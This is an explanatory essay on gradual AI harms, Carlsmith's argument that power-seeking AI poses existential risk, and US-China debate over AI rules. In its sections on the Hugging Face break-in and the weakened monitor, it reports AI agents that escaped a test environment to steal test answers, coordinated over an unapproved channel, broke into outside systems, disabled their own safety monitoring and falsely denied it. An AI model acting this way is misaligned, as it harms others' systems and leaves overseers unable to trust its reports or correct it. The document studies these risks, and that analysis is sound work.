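Researchers cannot yet observe disempowerment on this scale, but they can study smaller changes that might contribute to it. In 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

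About 93 per cent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, a figure that Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) also quotes. If only 7 per cent lacked one, at least 26 of the 33 per cent with AI companions must have had one. The loneliness finding therefore cannot mean that most of them used AI because they had no friends.

The survey cannot show whether AI companions make people lonely. Lonely people may seek them out, or something else may cause both. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that the young people's wellbeing had more to do with safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than with online habits. A teenager from an unsafe home might well be lonelier and also talk more to a chatbot. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University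 found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet also use AI socially. It then surveyed 1,000 of these users about their relationships with chatbots, but did not include non-users for comparison.

A randomised trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids much of this problem. The researchers asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, chosen at random. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03; if the longer break had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

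Few participants used AI mainly for company, and 84 per cent used it most often for productivity. When they could not ask a chatbot for help, they asked other people, and that seems to have brought them into contact. A rule that covered only companion apps would miss this effect.

The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, and people who agree to give up AI for two weeks may make a special effort to see friends. Two weeks after the group that gave up AI had gone back to it, the difference in loneliness remained and was, if anything, larger (−0.16). Perhaps the break changed their habits, in which case using AI again did not simply make them lonely again, at least not within two weeks.

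### Skills that people stop practising

Most controlled evidence on lost skills concerns learning. In an experiment that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam that everyone took unaided. The version that gave hints raised practice scores even more and did not lower exam scores.

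Experts may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something other than reliance on AI may explain the drop.

A profession can also lose competence even if its current members keep their skills. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms are using AI to close off the junior jobs in which people become experts. Firms save money now but face a shortage of experts when their senior staff retire. The argument is based on incentives rather than measurements.

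Losing a skill does not always reduce wellbeing. Few people miss doing long division by hand, because calculators are cheap and reliable. The loss matters more when the tool may fail, when someone has to check its output, or when the practice is valuable in itself, like writing to a friend.

### Shared facts and public decisions

Self-government depends on people being able to find out what is happening and argue about it. Kasirzadeh distinguishes damage to public sources, such as fake documentary evidence, from damage to private ones, such as a message that imitates a relative. Fakes can mislead people, and once they are common they can also make people doubt real evidence. For example, a minister recorded taking a bribe can claim that the recording is fake.

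People have tried to influence elections in this way. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, cite altered audio clips and automated accounts that helped to inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and a later attempt to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. These attempts may not have affected the election results, and the Kenyan vote took place before ChatGPT existed, so such attempts evidently do not require advanced AI.

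Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 million of a country's 10 million voters see a fake and 1 per cent of them switch from one candidate to the other. That moves 20,000 votes and changes the gap between the candidates by 40,000, or 0.4 percentage points, which would change the result only in a very close election. The damage to trust could be larger and last longer, but it is harder to separate from the other reasons people distrust politicians.

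Automated administration may weaken self-government more quietly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a cycle in which citizens can no longer discuss a welfare decision with anybody, so some give up and others protest. Officials then treat the protest as an attack on their authority and become more defensive, even though it contains information about errors that they cannot get from the automated system. The cycle is theoretical, but its first half resembles what happened in Australia.

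### How officials word the threat

UN texts tend to describe slow harms in terms of rights, development and fairness. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution warning that improper or malicious use of AI could widen the digital divide between countries, reinforce inequality and undermine the integrity of information. The resolution presents these gradual harms mainly as obstacles to sustainable development. António Guterres told the Security Council in 2023 that inaction would fail "present and future generations". The phrase covers both meanings of "long-term", but he did not say what either group stood to lose.

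Many African governments emphasize other concerns. Iluobe and Selvan, who read speeches and national strategies from across the continent, open with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." For Abiy, the slow danger is falling behind. That could also harm long-term wellbeing, since a country that adopts AI late may have worse clinics and schools for decades.

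When these governments do discuss risk, they mostly mention disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan find little mention of the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy or dependence on foreign technology. Poverty is one explanation, and some people argue that Africa should not talk about AI at all while many Africans lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only part of the explanation, because dependence is already growing and large technology companies help decide which problems governments notice.

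Kenya's strategy is an exception. It warns of "data colonialism" and the power of online platforms. The term "data colonialism" describes a gradual shift in who controls information as a wrong that somebody is committing, and links it to a colonial history Kenyans know well.

### Harms with no culprit and no date

Most slow harms lack such a phrase. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent causes a gradual loss of control and no single event defines it. Politicians therefore have little to say about blame, which is half of what Benford and Snow call diagnostic framing. If a million people each save an hour by asking a chatbot instead of a colleague, none of them has done anything wrong, and each would have to give up that hour to restore what they have lost together.

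Slow harms also seldom make the news clearly worse from one day to the next. Suppose that 60 per cent of adults feel able to challenge an official decision, and that the share falls by half a percentage point a year, reaching 45 per cent after 30 years. An annual survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so no two consecutive surveys would show a clear change. It would take about nine years for a survey to show a statistically clear difference from the first, and researchers would still have to show that AI was responsible.

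Politicians have personal reasons to notice faster harms first. Iluobe and Selvan point out that a deepfake may show the politician's own face. But nobody can film a decline in civic competence, and most of the people it would affect worst are too young to vote or not yet born.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare texts from three camps in the AI debate: people who fear extinction, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and critics who concentrate on present injustice. They argue that each camp's story makes the future look more settled than it is and so narrows the policies that seem worth considering. Accumulative risk doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. It begins with the present harms the critics describe and may end in the catastrophe the first camp fears, so either camp can regard it as a distraction.

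Kasirzadeh's proposed network of monitors would help only if it had a baseline. To learn in 2040 whether AI has weakened doctors' judgement or people's friendships, researchers will need measurements from people who do not yet rely on it, and such people are becoming harder to find.

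## Loss of human control over AI

People could lose influence gradually without any AI system acting against them. An older, more dramatic fear is that a very capable system will pursue a goal nobody intended, gather the means to achieve it, and become impossible to stop before people understand what is happening. Rishi Sunak meant this in 2023 when he spoke of humanity losing control of AI completely.

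Official reports use "loss of control" for events of very different severity. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, applies the term whenever people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, so a failure that lasted one weekend could qualify. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a graver case in which systems operate outside anyone's control, which might happen if they became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades such events by severity. At the highest level, corrective measures no longer work and the harm reaches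 national scale.

None of these definitions requires anyone to die. Extinction is a further claim, and it needs a longer argument.

### The argument step by step

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the best-known version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He begins by predicting that people will build systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them achieve their goals. Companies will have strong reasons to build them, because so much valuable work requires planning. "Goal" here describes only behaviour. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that its moves reliably lead to a win, whether or not it has feelings about the result.

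An AI system's goals may differ from what people intend. Developers shape a modern system's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour that scores well in training. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

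The concern about losing control of AI rests on a claim that philosophers call instrumental convergence, which is that many different goals give a system the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. A system trying to cure a disease or win a lawsuit will do better with more money, computing power and access, and it can't do either once it is off. It would have these reasons even if it didn't hate people or fear death. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. A capable system with the wrong goal might actively work against the people trying to contain it.

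People would then have to fail to notice or correct the problem in time. Carlsmith does not take this for granted. He expects smaller failures first, which could lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. He also describes several ways in which correction could fail:

- AI could improve so quickly that people have little time to learn from small failures.
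- Safe methods could cost more or work less well, so that careful developers lose ground to careless ones.
- A system could behave well for as long as people are able to stop it, and change only when the risk of being caught is worth taking.

The last of these requires a system to understand its own situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore separately lists the claim that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

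Finally, the loss could be permanent, since a system that no longer depended on people would have little reason to give power back. Carlsmith counts this as an existential catastrophe even if people survive, because it would drastically reduce the value of the futures open to civilisation. He doubts that very intelligent systems would discover what is right and do it. A program designed to lose at chess, for example, would not conclude that it should win just because it became more intelligent. He does not claim that humans have a right to rule for ever, and he thinks that sharing power with AI might one day be the right choice, but he wants people to make that choice deliberately.

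### From six premises to 5 per cent

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Why it might be false | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful systems that plan become feasible | 65% | Progress may take longer | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of narrow tools may do the same work | 52% |
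| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove the tendency to seek power | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier, smaller failures may prompt people to act | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People may contain it | 5.4% |
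| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A future that AI controls may turn out well | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 per cent

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but gave no new figures for the separate premises. He had never treated the numbers as precise. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and when he put low and high values into the formula, he got answers from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

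Because the formula is a product, doubling any one of the probabilities doubles the answer. The table below changes one or two at a time and keeps the others the same.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Powerful systems are feasible and people have incentives to build them (both 100%) | 9.9% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build: 40% becomes 80% | 10.3% |
| Systems seek power and do great damage: 65% becomes 5% | 0.4% |
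| The problem grows to cover humanity: 40% becomes 10% | 1.3% |
| Loss of power is a catastrophe: 95% becomes 100% | 5.4% |

As of December 2026, AI agents plan and carry out long tasks, and AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures. A reader could reasonably treat the first two premises as true or nearly true, which brings the estimate to about 10 per cent. Even that may be too low on Carlsmith's own reasoning. He put the chance that safe systems would be difficult to build at only 40 per cent, partly because researchers would have up to 50 years to work on the problem. If powerful systems arrive in the first six of those years, researchers will have had much less time. But someone who thinks today's models have been easier to steer than people feared in 2021 should lower the 40 per cent figure.

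The method has its own biases. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so an argument with more premises tends to look less likely. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and got about 5 per cent again, but he had chosen the figures to be consistent. He also notes that a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of his premises is false, which makes his result a lower bound. But he suspects that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and admits that the people he talks to most about AI are unusually worried about it, so his estimate may instead be too high.

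These numbers are mainly useful for showing where people disagree, and they do not measure anything. Two officials whose totals are 0.4 and 10 per cent may agree about almost everything except whether AI systems will seek power.

### Would a system go that far for power?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument is weakest on that point. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that a system will therefore pursue it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of intelligent systems would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost its own. A slightly wrong goal is not enough, since a system that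 cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would threaten nobody.

Thorstad thinks the usual evidence does not support the stronger claim. The tomato and key experiments involved simple agents, whereas language models already understand a good deal about what people value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a scenario in which a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this scenario to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused, explaining that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

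Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of decision problems, agents with most possible sets of rewards do better by keeping their options open. Being switched off closes every option. In a simplified example, switching off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, staying on is the better choice three times out of four.

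Thorstad replies that engineers could replace the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With 300 such states, the same reasoning would favour going there 300 times out of 303, or 99 per cent of the time. Either engineers can remove the danger very easily, or real agents do not choose by counting outcomes, in which case the theorem is of little use for predicting their behaviour. Thorstad leans towards the second conclusion. There are many ways to harm an old woman crossing the road and few ways to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. Training favours some values over others rather than picking them at random. Even an agent that avoids being switched off need not want to disempower anyone.

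This is a strong criticism of the proofs, but it does not show that the premise is false. Thorstad also criticizes a broader claim than Carlsmith's premise, which requires only that *some* systems in use seek power and that the damage adds up. Even a rare tendency would matter. If companies ran 100 million agents a day and one in ten million went badly wrong, there would be ten such cases a day, though these would not amount to ten catastrophes, and the well-behaved agents could help to stop the others.

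GPT-4o's refusal is weaker evidence because it shows only what a model writes when asked about an obviously monstrous plan, not what an agent will do several days into a task it cannot finish honestly. Events in July 2026 provided some evidence of how agents behave in that situation.

### Human weakness and the time to step in

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs objections that appear mostly in newspapers and interviews. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Another is that human weakness is the real problem. On this view, AI becomes dangerous only when designers are careless, users believe the hype, or leaders are reckless, and because society already has good reasons to correct these faults, it need not devote much to studying a takeover by machines.

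Swoboda and colleagues agree that better human conduct would reduce many of the risks, but they think the conclusion goes too far. People have to work out how a takeover could happen before they can know which faults matter most, just as a hospital has to know how infections spread before it can tell staff which mistakes to avoid. Several research groups could also each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. If their failure to foresee this counts as another human weakness, then every accident with any technology comes from human weakness by definition, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. People may also be unable to overcome their limits in time. Leading researchers disagree so widely about the danger that at least one group must be badly wrong.

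Other critics argue that people will have plenty of time to step in. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argue that even a superintelligent system would need people to supply electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until machines could run the whole economy, and that people could reconsider long before then. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

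Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system would, by definition, plan and persuade better than people. It could earn money, recruit human helpers, and place copies of itself where nobody could delete them all. This answers Schmidt only if the system is already superintelligent. A less capable one would still depend on data centres and their staff, and Carlsmith thinks it far from certain that such a system would win a contest with humanity. The best time to intervene is therefore before AI becomes much more capable than people.

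At that stage people must recognise that a system is dangerous and agree not to build or use it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people will do either. Models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and when an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory paused. But after the incident of July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. So a company can stop, at least after a serious failure in its own systems, though its rivals may not do the same.

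### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, but had not given them direct access to the internet. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

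OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), identified the models' attempts to cheat as a main cause of the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through an unapproved channel. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Most already had the right answer but expected the test to check how they had found it as well. OpenAI's version did not, so the further effort gained them nothing.

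The incident is evidence for two steps of the argument. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks within the rules, but many tried to pass by whatever route worked. Some then stopped working on their own tasks and collected information and access that might be useful to the whole group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, in a company's working systems. It falls far short of the evidence Thorstad demands, because OpenAI does not describe any agent that sought power over people in general.

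The agents' behaviour also bears on Thorstad's confidence in moral understanding. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then noted that it still needed the solution. Another stopped because it judged that harming real systems would be wrong, but resumed when a fellow agent sent it a "go" message. Both could tell what was right but did otherwise. But the scruples that the models had gained from training sometimes did guide their actions. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

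Human control of the agents failed more than once before it succeeded. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the unapproved channel and reaching the internet. Managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Staff rebuilt the affected system, and agents soon found another way onto the internet. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, nearly eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs. People did step in, as the critics expect, but they missed an earlier chance to do so.

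The incident also offers support to those who blame human weakness. OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In later trials, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Still, the staff had failed to guard against a group of agents working around their controls, so a study of how AI might escape would have helped them.

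The incident offers little evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, ran on OpenAI's computers, and obtained limited private data. OpenAI deactivated the main model, restricted access to it, and reports no resistance. The company calls the incident a "warning shot", the term Carlsmith used for the smaller failures he expected to come first. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

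### A health portal and a weakened monitor

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

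The delay matters more for the question of control than the damage does. Schmidt assumed that people would notice a dangerous system and switch it off, but a government cannot respond to something it does not know about. An agent that did serious harm could have had three months before the officials responsible for the portal learned of it. However, the breach does not show that agents are gaining lasting power, and its minor effects are very far from a threat to human survival.

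In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that the company thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish their work. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

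These cases bear most directly on whether people would notice a problem in time, because they depend on monitoring to do so. The false denial is especially troubling, since staff often ask an agent what it has done and may act on the reply. But language models also make false statements by mistake, so the denial does not prove that the agent meant to hide anything. A system that switched off its monitor to pursue a secret long-term plan would be strong evidence for Carlsmith's argument. Neither case is known to have involved such a plan, and OpenAI found out about both.

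### How much of the fear is still theoretical

According to Computer Weekly, the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* says that AI systems are not yet capable of creating loss-of-control scenarios, and that there is too little evidence to determine when or how such scenarios might arise. The report's wording has not changed, but Bengio and colleagues had collected their evidence by December 2025, before any of these incidents.

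Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report, also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its assessment of the Hugging Face incident on 21 September. He names three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in a real system that summer. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

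Whether people have already lost control of an AI system therefore depends on the definition. For some days in July, OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents, which fits the panel's definition. The February report's definition requires a system to be outside everyone's control, and the agents never were, because Hugging Face and then OpenAI were able to stop them.

The panel gives two readings of the incident. The milder one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The more serious one is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals that nobody chose, and can lead them to break safety rules on purpose and hide it. OpenAI's findings give some support to each. The hundredfold improvement with ordinary safeguards favours the milder reading, since it suggests that known precautions are largely effective. But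 OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. If training strengthens this behaviour, better containment will not be enough, particularly once agents can understand the containment measures and plan around them.

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given two days after the panel's assessment came out, was much less cautious. Bengio told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that agents had done things that would be crimes if a human had done them. The comparison conveys how serious the acts were, but they are evidence only of danger on the same scale, just as a break-in does not show that the intruder could take over a country.

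Officials have begun to treat loss of control as something to measure. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to assessing this risk. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that policy circles often regard the subject as close to science fiction. It expects humans to lose control gradually and wants governments to watch for early signs.

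People have observed only the early steps of the argument. Capable agents exist, companies have strong reasons to build them, and some agents have pursued unintended goals and gathered access that might be useful later. Carlsmith's fourth premise involves more than $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he stresses that even this is far from the disempowerment of humanity. It would be evidence that the later steps were getting closer if an agent kept itself running on computers nobody had given it and continued to work against people after they discovered it, but OpenAI's accounts of what happened in July do not describe such an agent.

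## The argument that rules would lose the race with China

On 11 February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The summit was part of a series Britain had started at Bletchley Park. Vance expected AI to transform medicine, the economy and national security, and said its future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He did not dismiss every safety concern, but he thought too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He told governments to be suspicious when a large company asked for safety rules, since these might mainly protect the company. He also warned them against depending on cheap technology from authoritarian states.

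Vance believed that AI was powerful, and his case against rules depends on that belief, because losing the race would otherwise matter little. American legislators who wanted more caution shared the belief and disagreed with him mainly about how to respond. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. In one, four US senators from both parties cited experts who thought advanced AI could one day help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. In another, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction.

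### Autumn 2026 in Washington

The dispute intensified in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had done research for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

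On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI progress had accelerated sharply since the summer and that companies should improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wrote that a company that refuses to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, while one that builds it too fast is reckless. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed.

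Congress had little time to respond, since the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed moving quickly. He told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that he preferred a "partnership" with the companies.

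The next day the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for every senator. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that he wanted it to cover tests of the most advanced AI, China's access to chips, and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Schumer was worried about China too, but he concluded that "if Trump does not act, Congress must". President Donald Trump wrote the same day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

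Both parties were divided. Johnson's fellow Republican Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted the special session he had warned against. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, was co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Other Democrats mostly favoured safety reviews or compulsory reports of catastrophic risks, while Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, wanted a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

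Vance rejected a slowdown and called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). The political scientist Dave Karpf was also suspicious of the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that preserve the current ranking. Vance treated the companies' interest as a reason to have fewer rules, while Karpf wanted somebody other than the companies to write them.

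On 24 September Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Trump had just written that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) argued that the administration and its allies were by then almost alone in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules.

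Over the next two months, Trump became much more willing to acknowledge AI's risks, but his opposition to regulation hardly changed. In October he set up a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI, which he called "super intelligence", was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reported that he also said in the speech, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

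The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes what members planned for January. Sanders had declared a national emergency over AI and repeated his call for a pause. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan compared AI to nuclear power, another dangerous new technology that the country had managed to limit. Beyer, George Whitesides of California and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one. The article also cites a poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but that term is broad enough to cover Lieu's shutdown switch, Sanders's ban and whatever measures Trump intended.

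### The race argument in steps

Johnson's warning is a short version of an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

- The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive military and economic advantage.
- Safety rules slow down the country that leads.
- Its rival will not restrain itself.
- Therefore safety rules put the nation in danger.

People who reject this argument's conclusion often accept most of its premises. Amodei, for example, takes the Chinese threat very seriously and still wants American companies to slow down.

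### How much a lead is worth

A lead is decisive only if the rival cannot soon catch up. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years after 1945, but the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during that time. A lead of a few months in AI would normally give less of an advantage. Followers can learn from published research and use distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers. Much of the economic gain also goes to countries that use AI well, even if they didn't invent it. In Shenzhen, Xi urged his neighbours to use AI to upgrade their industries.

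A short lead could still matter a great deal if AI systems started to improve themselves quickly, because a gap of months might then widen until nobody could close it. Some people in the industry expect this. Coxon fears the same situation because nobody may be able to control the result. The lead therefore matters most when a rushed project is most dangerous, and an official who thinks a few months could settle the balance of power has a strong reason to want the first such system to do what its makers intend.

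### Which rules would slow anyone down

The proposals in Congress would slow AI development by very different amounts. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China. A law requiring a shutdown switch might add a few days of engineering work. A month of testing before each release would make customers wait, but researchers could work on the next model in the meantime, so the lead might barely shrink. A two-year pause that applied only to American companies would eliminate the lead unless something also held China back. Johnson's phrase "to try to regulate AI" covers all of these proposals without distinguishing between them.

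Defenders of the argument can reply that rules accumulate. Each may be easy to follow, but a developer has to follow all of them, and a vague one can cause more delay than expected. This is a good reason to estimate the burden of each rule before passing it, but not to assume that the burden is always high.

Some of the race is also between American companies. A federal law that applied to both OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce the commercial pressure on each to hurry, without changing which of them was ahead. Whether the law helped China would depend on how much it delayed the companies.

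American rules might even slow China. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that Chinese companies would have less to draw on if American companies had less capable models. China would slow down much more if its companies learn mostly from American models than if they have their own methods. This effect would not prevent China from overtaking the United States if American progress stopped.

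Weak safety standards can damage the security that the race is supposed to protect. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that armed forces that rush to adopt unreliable models will make mistakes and give adversaries flaws to exploit. Getting a targeting system a year before an opponent is of little use if the opponent can mislead it. Their argument concerns AI in defence and critical infrastructure, so it supports strict testing there more than slower AI development everywhere.

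### What Chinese officials say about restraint

Chinese official statements give some evidence against the prediction that China will not restrain itself. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for tests that become stricter as the risk rises and supported discussions in the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. In 2024 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards told providers of generative AI to treat with caution any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". Xi appealed for human control in September and did so again in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

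Official Chinese AI "safety" includes controlling content. The standard that mentions self-replication also lists content that "violates core Socialist values" as a main security risk, and tells providers to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row. A government can enforce these content rules strictly and still do little about systems that escape control.

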